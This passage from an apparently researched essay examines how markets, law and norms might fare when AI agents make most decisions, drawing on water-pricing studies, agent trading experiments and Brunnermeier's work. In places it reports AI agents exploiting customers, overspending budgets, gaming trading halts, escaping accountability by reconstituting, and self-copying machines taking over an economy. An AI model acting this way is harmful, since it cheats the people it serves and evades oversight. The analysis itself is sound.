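# Markets, regulation and social norms when AI agents make most decisions

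## How markets, law and norms coordinate people, and what they assume about them

A coordination mechanism is a standing arrangement that fits many parties' actions together without one party deciding everything. Markets do this with prices, states with rules they enforce, and communities with shared expectations about how to behave. All three developed among people. Since about 2025, companies have been selling AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as buying, negotiating or filing, without approval of each step. If agents come to make most economic and political decisions, whether these mechanisms keep working will depend on what they required of people.

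### A town short of water

When a dry summer leaves a town's reservoir half empty, the utility can raise the price of water. Households then choose their own cuts, such as letting the lawn go brown or taking shorter showers, so nobody has to decide for the whole town. Economists measure this response as a price elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. Pioneer Institute's *Managing Water Demand* puts it at −0.3 to −0.4 for American homes, so a 10% price rise cuts use by 3 to 4%. In *Do Conservation Policies Work?*, Browne, Gazze and Greenstone (2020) used hourly meter readings from more than 82,300 households in Fresno, California, during the 2011–2017 drought. They found an elasticity of 0.16 (ignoring the minus sign) for the marginal rate, which is the price of the next gallon, and 0.39 for the average rate. The Fresno households seem to have responded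 more to their total bill than to the price of the next gallon, which is the price that textbooks assume consumers respond to.

The town can also ban hosepipes. In England, section 76 of the Water Industry Act 1991 lists the uses that a water company may forbid, from watering a garden to filling a paddling pool, and the company must notify its customers before enforcing a ban. According to the Environment Agency's *Why do we have temporary use (hosepipe) bans during a drought?* (2025), past bans cut the water that companies put into their pipes by 3 to 5%. Individual companies report larger savings. Yorkshire Water reported a 10% fall in domestic use in 2025, and Anglian Water reported a 9% fall in demand in 2026. Bans tend to come when everyone already knows about the drought, so some of that saving might have happened anyway.

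A social norm is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. In comments under the Environment Agency's page, one reader disapproves of a neighbour hosing down his drive ("Not good"). Several others ask why they should save water while the water companies' own pipes leak, which shows how a norm weakens once people think that others are not doing their share.

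Home water reports, which are letters or emails comparing a household's use with its neighbours', give a rough measure of this pressure. *Automated Enforcement of Irrigation Regulations and Social Pressure for Water Conservation* (West, Fairlie and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of such reports among nearly 17,000 households in Burbank, California. The reports cut use by about 3%, which is typical of earlier trials. Pressure from a neighbour in person may well have a stronger effect, since a letter is milder. General appeals to save water seem to do less. In Fresno, Browne and colleagues found that officials' statements about the crisis raised awareness but saved no water. They attributed 40–44% of the fall in use to price rises and 45–51% to the loss of one permitted watering day a week. These policies were not randomised, and the researchers treat the split with caution.

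Prices, bans and disapproval all work through the same loop. Someone reads a signal and responds to it, and a correction follows if the response was too weak or the signal was wrong.

| | Signal | Who reads it | Response | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A higher rate on the bill | The household that pays | Less watering, a mended leak | The rate rises again if the reservoir keeps falling, and drops when it refills |
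| Hosepipe ban | A public notice | The household, and whoever watches for violations | The hose stays on its hook | Warnings and fines; after enough rain the company lifts the ban |
| Disapproval | A remark over the fence, a comparison with the street | A household that cares what the neighbours think | Watering stops, or moves out of sight | Cooler relations with those who carry on |

Water is an imperfect example of a market because, as West and colleagues point out, competition rarely sets its price. A utility or council sets it instead. In a competitive market, buyers and sellers would correct the price themselves, without meeting to decide it.

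### Four human traits

Each loop relies on facts about people so ordinary that hardly anyone writes them down. A mechanism is human-scale when it depends on them.

People's understanding is limited, and roughly equal. A household can respond sensibly to a water bill without knowing anything about reservoirs, but it cannot predict the utility's every move and plan around it. Rules also allow for limited understanding. In May 2015, Burbank restricted outdoor watering to Tuesdays and Saturdays, before 9 a.m. and after 6 p.m. A neighbour who saw someone watering needed to know only the day and time to spot a violation.

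They also react at human speed, taking minutes at the fastest and often weeks. The feedback delay is the time between a change in a system and the response meant to correct it. Burbank's council tightened its rule four years into a drought, and its utility took until July to try a new way of enforcing it. These delays were tolerable because no household can drain a reservoir overnight by watering its lawn.

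A person is also one lasting individual whom others can find and punish. Burbank's fines for watering too often started at $100, then rose to $200 and $500 for later violations. Rising fines make sense only if the city can match a second offence to the person who committed the first. States worked hard to make people identifiable. In their survey chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) recall that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames on its subjects as early as the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them. Companies must register before they can sue or be sued. Software fits this scheme badly because it can run in many copies at once, and Hadfield (2024) notes in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents* that an agent could "disappear" and "reconstitute" itself.

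Finally, institutions depend on people. A utility needs customers who pay and staff who turn up, and a council needs votes. This dependence is a large part of why either one takes complaints seriously. It is also central to the worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over economies, states and culture as they are replaced step by step, without a sudden takeover.

### Agents with and without a principal

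A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. For example, a garden controller might read the water price each hour and run the sprinklers for its owner when water is cheap. The controller doesn't fear fines or care what the neighbours think, but its owner does, and the city can fine the owner. So when an agent has an effective principal, these human traits still affect what the agent does, through the principal.

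Holding a person liable for what an AI agent does can be difficult. Hadfield and Koh observe that a principal's liability normally covers only what the agent had actual or apparent authority to do, and that few legal regimes hold anyone liable for what they could not foresee or control. The instructions people give agents are also getting vaguer. The standard example, from Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, is an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform over a few months. Hadfield argues that if such an agent cheats a supplier, the person who started it may be hard to trace, and even if that person is found, a court may hesitate to blame them for behaviour nobody could have predicted.

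An agent has no effective principal when nobody is both accountable for what it does and able to stop it, even though its account may still be in someone's name. Evidence that markets, law and norms work well with closely controlled agents is weak evidence about how they would work with agents that have no effective principal.

### What "still works" can mean

People who disagree about whether markets or laws will "still work" are often asking different questions. One is whether a mechanism coordinates behaviour, so that actions fit together. Another is whether it serves people's interests, and a third is whether people can correct it when it goes wrong. In practice, a mechanism can pass one of these tests and fail another, as in Fresno.

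For years the city relied on inspectors, known as water cops, to enforce its limits on summer watering. In 2016 it had five, all part-time. That summer 68% of households broke the limits at least once, and the city punished 0.4% of violations. The limits did little to coordinate households' watering, even though residents could change them through their council at any time.

Deterrence means preventing an act by making its expected penalty exceed the violator's gain. This requires *pF* > *g*, where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* the fine and *g* the gain. With *p* at 0.004, a $50 fine costs a violator 20 cents on average, which is less than a green lawn is worth to most people who have one.

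*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in the summer of 2018 that randomly assigned Fresno households to enforcement either by human inspectors or by smart meters that detected every violation above a set hourly flow. Automated enforcement raised the share of households fined from 0.1% to 14.3%. It reduced violations by 17% and summer water use by about 3%, but increased complaints and disputes by 1,102%. The city suspended fines, weakened the rules and eventually all but outlawed automated enforcement.

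The meters coordinated behaviour better than the water inspectors did, and residents showed they could correct the meters. It is less clear whether the scheme served people's interests. Saving water in a dry state presumably helps most residents, but heavy users and the wealthy complained disproportionately, so the phone calls are a skewed sample of opinion. Browne and colleagues found that smaller fines led neither to more violations nor to fewer complaints, which suggests that getting caught mattered more than the money.

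The opposite case, coordination that does nothing for people, so far exists only in theory. In the September 2025 version of their chapter, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. A few "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from sound ones. In every stable equilibrium the mutants take over, all economic activity is AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This economy is still coordinated in the narrow sense that its plans fit together. The result depends on nobody being able to tell the machines apart reliably, so good enough inspection would undo it.

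### The central argument

The case for expecting trouble runs as follows.

1. Markets, law and norms each correct behaviour through a loop of signal, reader, response and correction.
2. In each loop, at least one link now depends on a human trait: limited understanding, human reaction time, a lasting and punishable individual, or the institution's need for people.
3. AI decision-makers remove that trait.
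4. Nothing replaces it.
5. So the mechanism degrades, which means that it does worse on at least one of the three tests.

Critics mostly reject premise 4. Hadfield and Koh accept much of the earlier premises, writing that legal and market institutions "were built by and for human agents" and that the identity and registration systems agents would need do not yet exist. But they call the outcome "a design choice", and Hadfield considers a register of AI agents "eminently doable". On this view, "nothing replaces it" describes 2026 fairly well but is a poor prediction.

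Burbank offers some evidence for the critics. Until July 2015, the city relied on utility employees and neighbours to report illegal watering. This approach worked so badly across California that most water agencies with such restrictions issued no penalties during the drought. Burbank's utility then used software to detect violations, running an algorithm once over a week of smart-meter data. Within days, the share of households that had ever received a violation notice rose from under 5% to about 39%. West and colleagues compared households just above the algorithm's cutoff with those just below it and found that the notices cut summer water use by 566 gallons a week, or 31%.

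(The gap between this 31% and Fresno's 3% is less strange than it looks. The Burbank figure covers households near the cutoff that the notices reached, whereas the Fresno figure averages over everyone assigned to the meters, including the many who never broke the rule.)

The Burbank result refutes the strong form of premise 4, that human traits are irreplaceable in principle. Its reach is limited, though, because people still handled the other steps. A householder opened the envelope, worried about the fine and reset the sprinklers. Some also worked around the rule. Water use fell by 756 gallons in forbidden hours but rose by 190 in permitted ones, for a net saving of 566. An agent that optimised against the rule full-time would presumably offset more of the saving.

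Premise 2 is also disputed. Some coordination rests on convention, a shared practice that each party follows because the others do, without the need for disapproval or punishment. Driving on the left is the usual example, and a machine can do that as well as a person can. Premise 3 is much weaker for agents with an effective principal, because the principal still has the trait.

### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

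AI agents are not yet the main decision-makers in the economy or in government. Stock trading comes closest. In May 2026 the ECB, the euro area's central bank, put algorithmic trading based on machine learning at 60 to 70% of equity volume in the United States and other major markets, but it described agentic systems, which carry out tasks with minimal oversight, as still to come. Retail investors are getting them first. In September the brokerage Robinhood began offering trading agents to millions of users, who can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). Professionals expect to wait longer, judging by the title of a November article, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026).

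Hadfield and Koh date OpenAI's Codex, an autonomous agent for multi-step software engineering, to May 2025. Such an agent does skilled work inside a firm, but writing code to order doesn't set prices or enforce rules. The role of agents in government is less clear. CCAF's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from a research centre at Cambridge, devotes part of a chapter to regulators' own use of AI, including for supervision in Latin America. Using AI to help supervise banks gives it much less authority than letting an agent make rulings would.

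Shopping has the best data, because each holiday season produces new figures. Americans spent a record $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday, 30 November 2026, and AI traffic to retail sites was up 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Most of those visitors then made their purchases themselves. The head of Accenture Song, a marketing consultancy, estimated that agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*. The payments company Adyen put agents at less than 0.5% of the transactions it processed. Stripe, another payments company, recorded $20 million in agent orders, about 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments that Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, gives for the same days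 a year earlier.

Trust is part of the explanation. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) gives survey figures showing that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

Purchases by AI agents are growing very fast, from almost nothing. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention company, counted 197 times as many agent orders in the last days of November as in the 2025 peak season. The Accenture Song executive whom Lichtenberg quotes expects agents to make about 10% of purchases around Cyber Monday 2027, though consultancies have a commercial interest in such forecasts because they sell advice on the subject.

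How agents buy may matter as much as how often they buy. In early September, only 15% of agent orders on the Forter network went through the web pages that shops build for people, and the rest used protocols made for agents. Later that month Meta launched Muse, an agent that clicks through a shop's pages as a person would. By the last week of November, 80% of agent orders went through those pages. Forter warns shops that such agents resemble the bots their filters are meant to stop, and advises them to check the identity and intent behind each order instead.

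## How much understanding a market needs

The first human trait on the list was limited and roughly equal understanding. Whether markets suffer when AI agents remove it depends on what traders have to understand. For markets to work, almost nobody has to understand the whole economy, but people do have to know what they want and what they would give up for it. How well traders should understand each other is much less settled, and the newest worries about AI agents are about that.

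### What prices spare people

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account in his 1945 essay against central planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that the knowledge a planner would need never exists in one place. Millions of people each hold a little of it, and much of it is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle this week.

In the essay's example, the price of tin rises because a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Firms that use tin cut back or switch to a substitute. The substitute then becomes more expensive, so its users economise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarce, and they would make the same decisions either way.

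This argument carries over easily to AI agents. A garden controller can water when the price is low without any information about the reservoir, just as its owner could. The controller may even do better, since it can respond to the price of the next gallon, while households in Fresno seemed to respond to their total bill. Markets didn't require anyone to understand the economy before AI agents, so it does no harm if nobody understands it now.

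Hayek assumed that the person on the spot knows their own circumstances. A manufacturer can see the price of tin but has to know what tin is worth to the business.

### Traders who pick prices at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how clever traders need to be. They used a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a private value for the good, and each seller had a private cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the greatest possible total gain that the traders achieved.

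Some markets had business students as traders. Others had computer programs that generated prices at random between 1 and 200. A third set used the same random programs but barred them from buying above their value or selling below their cost. Across five markets, the students' efficiency averaged about 98%. The unrestricted programs averaged about 78% and fell below 50% in one market. The restricted programs averaged almost 99%, although they had no memory, no strategy and no ability to learn.

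A small example shows where this efficiency comes from. Three buyers value a good at 10, 8 and 6, and three sellers have costs of 3, 5 and 9. The total gain is greatest when the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 3 and 5, which yields (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. Any single price between 6 and 8 keeps out the buyer at 6 and the seller at 9.

If the traders are paired at random, the buyer at 10 might meet the seller at 5, the buyer at 6 the seller at 3, and the buyer at 8 the seller at 9. The first two pairs trade and gain 5 and 3. The last pair cannot trade without a loss, so the total gain is 8, or 80% of the maximum.

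The six possible pairings have totals of 10, 10, 8, 8, 7 and 7, so random pairing averages 8.3. If everyone had to trade even at a loss, the total would always be 24 − 17 = 7. In this example, refusing to trade at a loss raises efficiency from 70% to 83%. An auction raises it further, because a buyer who values the good at 10 can bid higher than one who values it at 6 and so is more likely to get it.

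Later researchers qualified Gode and Sunder's result. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that the random programs' prices settle near the competitive level only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. In 2002 Paul Brewer and colleagues kept replacing the buyers and sellers who had traded, so that the pool never shrank. Human traders still found the competitive price, but the random programs did not. Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat objected in 2007 that refusing to trade at a loss is already rational behaviour, so Gode and Sunder had not shown that the auction's rules alone produce the result.

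That last objection matters most for AI agents. The restriction works only if a trader knows the value or cost that sets its limit. Gode and Sunder gave each program the correct number, but nobody can do that for an agent shopping on a person's behalf.

### Agents that have to guess what people want

The best evidence on agents trading for real people comes from two experiments that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran on its own staff. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they might sell or buy and how they wanted it to bargain. Each then got an agent with a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary English on the company's chat system, and nobody could step in once trading began.

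Four copies of the market ran in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. People carried out the deals from only one of the all-Opus markets, bringing in the goods and exchanging them. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

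Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. Comparing the same items across the four markets, Anthropic estimated that Opus sellers got $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which are sizeable differences given that the median item sold for $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference.

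People hardly noticed. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages alone are weak evidence because unfairness in opposite directions can cancel out, but satisfaction ratings also showed no significant difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily be chance, though with so few people, the comparison could also have missed a modest preference for the stronger model.

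The price gaps mostly transfer money between buyers and sellers. When Opus talks a buyer up from $38 to $65 for a bike, the seller gains $27 at the buyer's expense, but the bike is still sold. That is bad for people with weak agents, but it doesn't stop a market from moving goods to those who value them most. An agent that misjudges what its principal wants does more damage because the goods then go to the wrong people, as when one participant in Project Deal ended up with the same snowboard he already owned.

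In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to swap the book for one they would like. They also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check the agents' judgment. When comparing any two of those books, the agent and its principal agreed on which was better 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

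*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 201 people whose agents traded. By their own rankings, participants scored 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. Poorly represented preferences caused 85% of the shortfall. Agents that traded the same way but knew their principals' tastes perfectly would therefore have reached about 0.84. Bargaining and everything else accounted for only about 0.05 of the shortfall.

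So these agents traded well on poor information. A longer conversation or access to a person's past purchases would probably help, though what people choose can differ from what they say they want. Chen and colleagues point to financial advice, where the investments people picked did not always fit their stated risk preferences.

### What a price means when agents get people wrong

If, in the three-buyer example, the agent for the buyer who values the good at 6 decides it is worth 9, the apparent values become 10, 9 and 8, and the price settles between 8 and 9 instead of between 6 and 8. The buyer who actually values the good at 8 drops out. The buyer whose agent made the mistake pays at least 8 for something worth 6, and the true total gain falls from 10 to 8. Yet the market clears, and every trade looks profitable to the agents. The higher price also encourages sellers to make more of a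 good that people want less than the bids suggest.

Hadfield and Koh distinguish two kinds of harm. First, a mistake leaves a person with a worse bundle of goods at the going prices. Second, with enough such mistakes, prices stop reflecting how much people want some things relative to others. Producers who rely on agents could add mistakes of their own.

How far prices drift depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes. If one agent overrates hiking boots and another underrates them, the errors roughly cancel in a large market's price, though the people they shop for still get the wrong boots. Errors that many agents share do not cancel. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes tests by Allouah and colleagues (2025) in which shopping agents had systematic biases that depended strongly on the underlying model. If a few models do most people's shopping,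 prices will reflect those models' biases as if they were consumer demand.

Ordinarily, disappointed buyers correct this by sending things back, complaining or shopping elsewhere. That works for the man with two snowboards, but much less well for someone who overpaid by $3 or got their fourth-favourite book, because nothing prompts them to check. Such a market coordinates behaviour but serves people somewhat badly, and they don't use their power to correct it because they don't know anything is wrong.

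Some agents also fail to stay within a budget, which is the one thing Gode and Sunder's random programs needed to do. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyer agents negotiating with seller agents sometimes spent more than their users' budgets allowed. This is among the easier failures to fix, because a card with a spending limit stops overspending without anyone having to understand the agent. The limit will not stop an agent from buying the wrong thing within budget.

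### Trades that used to be too much trouble

Agents should be compared with real markets as well as with a perfect one. Ronald Coase observed in 1937 that using a market is costly, because people have to find each other, discover prices and bargain. These transaction costs prevent many worthwhile trades. Suppose a swap would leave two people better off by $5 in all, but each would need to spend a quarter of an hour arranging it. If they value their time at $20 an hour, arranging the swap costs them $5 each, or $10 in all, so they don't make it. The swap would go ahead if agents did the same work for a few cents.

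Project Deal looks like a case of this. Its participants listed more than 500 items, including a bag of 19 ping-pong balls that sold for $3, and few of them would have spent an evening haggling over such things. Of these volunteers at an AI company, 46% said they would pay for a similar service. The figure would presumably be lower among the general public, but it suggests that trading through a clumsy agent can be better than not trading.

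Cheap agents could also revive kinds of market that people found tiresome, since an agent can watch thousands of small auctions at once. Chen and colleagues note that eBay moved from auctions to posted prices, and that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, attract little trading except on prominent questions because human attention is scarce.

Lower transaction costs also cause problems. Employers used to learn something from a job application partly because it took effort to write. Chen and colleagues cite evidence from an online labour market that generative AI has already weakened this signal. If sending an offer takes no money or effort, everyone can send offers to everyone, and sorting through them becomes the new transaction cost. Agents can do the sorting too, provided they know what their principals want.

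The transaction-cost case seems strong for small, frequent purchases, where people would otherwise often buy carelessly or not at all. It is weaker for a house or a pension, because people already choose these carefully and the harm from a misjudged preference far outweighs the benefit of saving an afternoon.

### When traders know too much about each other

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Should Know What?* that a market often works worse when its traders know more about each other. They ran double auctions with three buyers and three sellers, as in the example above, and each trader was a separate copy of the same language model. In one condition the traders knew how the others ranked by value or cost, and in another they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

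Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains with rankings alone and 64.1% with exact figures. Grok 4.7 dropped from 97.4% to 62.1%, while Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed, from 93.6% to 92.0%.

With exact figures, the agents became greedier. Sellers running on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on all but one model bid further below their values. For example, if a seller with a cost of 5 knows that the buyer's value is 8, and the buyer knows the seller's cost, the seller might ask for 7.50 while the buyer bids 5.50, and a trade worth 3 fails. The auction usually matched the right buyers with the right sellers, and for Opus and Grok those pairs could have produced over 99% of the possible gains if their prices had met.

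In 1993, random programs with no information about the other traders scored higher than some of the best models of 2026 did with complete information. But the random programs had an advantage. Gode and Sunder let them keep bidding until they found a match, whereas Erdogan and colleagues' agents got one bid each and could not revise it. A second round would probably recover many of the lost trades.

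Knowing more about the other side can also help traders find good deals. In a separate game, pairs of agents bartered resources. With ten resources, good exchanges were hard to find, so knowing the other side's exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models. With two resources, the effect of this knowledge varied by model. It lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum and raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%.

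Clear reasoning can shrink a market. In George Akerlof's model of used cars, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not. A careful buyer works out that anyone willing to sell at $5,000 probably has a car worth less, and so offers less. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality of the cars left for sale. Chen and colleagues point out that this unravelling happens precisely when buyers reason correctly. A market that survives because people reason a bit sloppily could therefore shrink if fully rational agents did the buying.

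### Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding

The agents in those auctions were all equally well informed. The harder case is when AI agents can predict people much better than people can predict the agents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's annual Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) calls this asymmetric understanding and works out how it might affect prices.

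Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact that the other doesn't. A used-car seller may know that the gearbox is faulty, but the buyer knows what a gearbox is and can ask about it, hire a mechanic or demand a warranty. Brunnermeier is concerned about an agent whose way of making decisions cannot be put into terms its human counterpart could use. Asking the agent to explain a decision would not help much, because its explanation may not describe what actually caused the decision.

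The paper first defines understanding, always relative to some question. A question fixes a quantity *a* to be worked out, a set *I* of changes in circumstances under which the answer must still hold, and a tolerance *ε*. Someone with a model *M* of the world understands the question if

‖*a*(*M*, *i*) − *a*(*M′*, *i*)‖ ≤ *ε*

for every change *i* in *I* and every model *M′* that adds correct detail to *M*. Put plainly, learning more of the truth would not change the answer by enough to matter. Doctors understood aspirin in this sense for some seventy years before anyone explained its mechanism in 1971. The explanation did not change how they prescribed it.

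Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands, in this sense, how the other will respond, while the other's best model of the first keeps making wrong predictions. Brunnermeier illustrates this with the 2016 match of the board game Go between the AI system AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Once they worked out the purpose of the move, the asymmetry about it disappeared.

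Being hard to explain is therefore necessary for the asymmetry but not enough. A program that behaves erratically is hard to explain but understands nothing. If two AI traders cannot understand each other, there is no asymmetry between them. Aspirin went unexplained for decades without causing trouble, because a pill doesn't change its behaviour in response to people's expectations, as an AI trader might.

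Brunnermeier then turns to prices, which reflect each trader's private information because traders act on it. Other people infer that information from price changes. If copper jumps, for example, they conclude that somebody probably knows something about a mine. That inference requires a rough idea of how traders turn news into orders. If most orders come from models that nobody can interpret, the price may contain as much information as before, but people can no longer infer it.

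In the paper's bad scenario, human traders who cannot tell why a price moved are reluctant to bet against the move, so it goes further. Less sophisticated investors leave because prices no longer protect them from better-informed traders. Central banks are especially vulnerable because the agents train on their speeches, minutes and past decisions, while the banks learn less and less from the bond market about what investors expect. Traders could then arrange their positions so that a central bank has to rescue them, and the bank might see the trap only afterwards, as the Go commentators did.

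This is a worst case that could happen, and the argument includes no measurement of whether it has begun. Brunnermeier expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the dangers.

### How worried to be about it

Hayek's example of tin users suggests one reply to Brunnermeier's argument. They responded to the price without needing to work out what had caused it. Most people use prices this way, including a household that sees its water bill go up. So if prices become harder to interpret, this should mainly harm those who read them for information, such as investors and central banks. Their mistakes affect everybody else through interest rates and investment, but the argument still doesn't imply that prices stop working.

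Another objection is that the damage isn't already obvious, even though computer programs do much of the trading in major stock markets and few investors outside the firms that run them can tell how they decide. Brunnermeier doesn't measure how informative prices have become, and lists better tests of market efficiency as future research. Defenders of the argument can reply that most of today's trading systems are narrow tools whose owners know what they are for, and that agents with broad discretion are barely in use yet.

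Another doubt is whether the agents are really so alien. Language models learned their categories from human writing, and a person can ask one what it is doing and check the answer against its behaviour. Programs that learn to trade by trial and error lack this background, and Brunnermeier treats the two as different technologies with different risks. People can also use AI tools to study AI traders. The paper expresses doubt that this would let central banks catch up, but gives little reason why a bank with a good enough model should stay behind.

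Go commentators needed little time to understand move 37, and Brunnermeier notes that human players became better and more inventive after AlphaGo. But the rules of Go never change, while traders in a market alter their strategies as soon as others catch on, so people might always be explaining strategies that traders have already changed.

### Brunnermeier's remedies

The main remedy is to split markets. One venue would handle slow, simple orders from people, and another the fast, AI-dominated trading. If the AI venue malfunctioned, trading could continue in the slow one, where human traders would have kept up their skills. Brunnermeier accepts that in normal times this would reduce liquidity, the ease of buying and selling without moving the price. Another difficulty is that the two venues would trade the same shares. Anyone allowed into both would profit from price differences between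 them, and this trading would transmit price changes from one to the other. Keeping AI agents out of the slow venue would also require a way to recognise them.

Brunnermeier is sceptical of simpler safeguards. Agents could learn to exploit automatic trading halts, and switching off all the AI traders at once would remove most of the market's liquidity just when it was needed. Requiring a person to approve large trades makes somebody legally responsible, but that person can't properly check a trade they don't understand. He would also like supervisors to have a more capable model than anyone they supervise has, before any new model is released to the public. That would be hard to arrange when private companies build the models.

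The advice for central banks is to make rules blunt, because a cleverer opponent can find more to exploit in a finely tuned rule than in a crude one. Deliberate vagueness about when a bank will step in would stop working, because agents could infer the hidden rule from the bank's past behaviour. Only real randomness, within limits announced beforehand, would keep the bank unpredictable. Blunt rules penalise sensible risks along with reckless ones, and the paper calls this a retreat. The case for adopting them now is weak, whereas preparing a slow venue or rehearsing the sudden loss of a widely used model looks worthwhile even if the bad scenario never happens.

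A simulation by Chen and colleagues offers some evidence on whether trading rules can protect people who are slower than the agents around them. It compared continuous trading with batch clearing, which collects orders and settles them all at one price. With simple programmed agents, slow traders lost an average of 3.4 under continuous trading and gained 9.2 under batch clearing. With Claude agents, that protection disappeared. A rule that seems safe against one kind of agent may therefore need retesting with each new kind. Batch clearing also matters for tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices high without any agreement.

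### Experts, and markets that need no guesswork

People have always traded with others who understand more than they do. A driver rarely knows whether the car needed a new clutch, even after paying for one. Economists call such services credence goods. In theory, selfish experts will treat customers honestly if the law makes them liable for inadequate work, or if customers can verify which service they received and experts set prices so that every service earns the same profit. When Uwe Dulleck, Rudolf Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested this with people in 2011, liability helped a great deal, but verifiability hardly helped at all.

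Alexander Erlei repeated the exercise with language models in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), using one-off encounters in which an expert had no reputation to protect. Markets of people were generally more efficient than markets of language models or mixed markets. Human experts were kinder to customers than a theory of pure self-interest predicts, and customers trusted them more. Language-model experts earned more than human experts, at their customers' expense.

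In another version, human experts could choose what goal to give a model acting for them. Many told it to do what was best overall instead of what paid them most. These markets did better than the purely human ones only when customers could see that choice. Customers therefore needed to know only what the expert had told the model to do, which is much easier to disclose than how the model made its decisions. In a real market, someone would also have to check that the disclosure was true and that the model followed its instructions.

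With matching mechanisms, participants don't need to understand the other side at all. A book swap could use top trading cycles, a method that Lloyd Shapley and Herbert Scarf published in 1974 and credited to David Gale. Everyone points to the owner of the book they want most. This always creates at least one loop, such as Ann to Ben to Carla and back to Ann. Everyone in a loop takes the book they wanted and leaves, and the rest repeat the process with the remaining books. Nobody can get a better book by lying about their preferences, so a brilliant agent has no advantage over a simple one that reports the same list. Chen and colleagues note that some school districts chose assignment systems with this property partly to protect families who report their true preferences from those who strategize.

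The theory takes the preference lists as given, but Project Swap suggests that agents make their mistakes in those lists. If an agent's ranking agrees with its principal's on 61% of pairs, top trading cycles will apply the agent's ranking correctly and still give the principal the wrong books.

A central procedure can do very well with language-model agents when their preferences are known. Erdogan and colleagues added a mediator to their bartering game that knew both sides' exact values and looked for the exchange with the greatest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. The outcomes were close to the best possible. When the two agents had the same information as the mediator and negotiated directly, they did worse than when they had only rankings. The arrangement requires a mediator that both sides trust with their private values, which the experimenters supplied in these tests.

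Agents shopping on the open internet have nothing similar yet. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* lists the technical standards that let an agent reach a resource, pay for it, and prove its identity and record, but none of them determines which agent gets the resource when several want it.

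## Speed: what happens when correction comes too late

Prices, fines and disapproval correct mistakes only after someone has made them, so some harm comes first. The amount of harm depends on the feedback delay, which is the time between a mistake and its correction. Human decision-makers usually acted at about the same pace as the people who corrected them, but an AI agent can place thousands of orders before the person responsible for it has read an alert.

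### Fast compared with what

Absolute speed is how much happens in a second, while relative speed compares how fast something changes with how fast people or programs can correct it. A town council can take its time over a watering rule because reservoirs empty slowly. On a stock exchange, a wrong price that lasts a thousandth of a second rarely affects anyone's pension, because other programs correct it as quickly as it arose.

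If the damage comes from one part of a loop running faster than the rest, it should appear mainly where agents speed up one part and leave the others to people. Every market run by agents would be in danger if absolute speed were the cause.

### How late a correction can be

Suppose a shop has 10 surplus crates of milk, and each day the manager adjusts the order to correct 80% of any surplus or shortage in the stock report. With up-to-date reports, the surplus falls to 2 crates and then to 0.4. If the reports are two days old, the manager does nothing for two days and then cuts the order by 8 crates three days in a row, because three consecutive reports show a surplus of 10. The shop ends up about 16 crates short. The manager then orders too much, the surplus reaches about 22 crates, and the swings keep growing.

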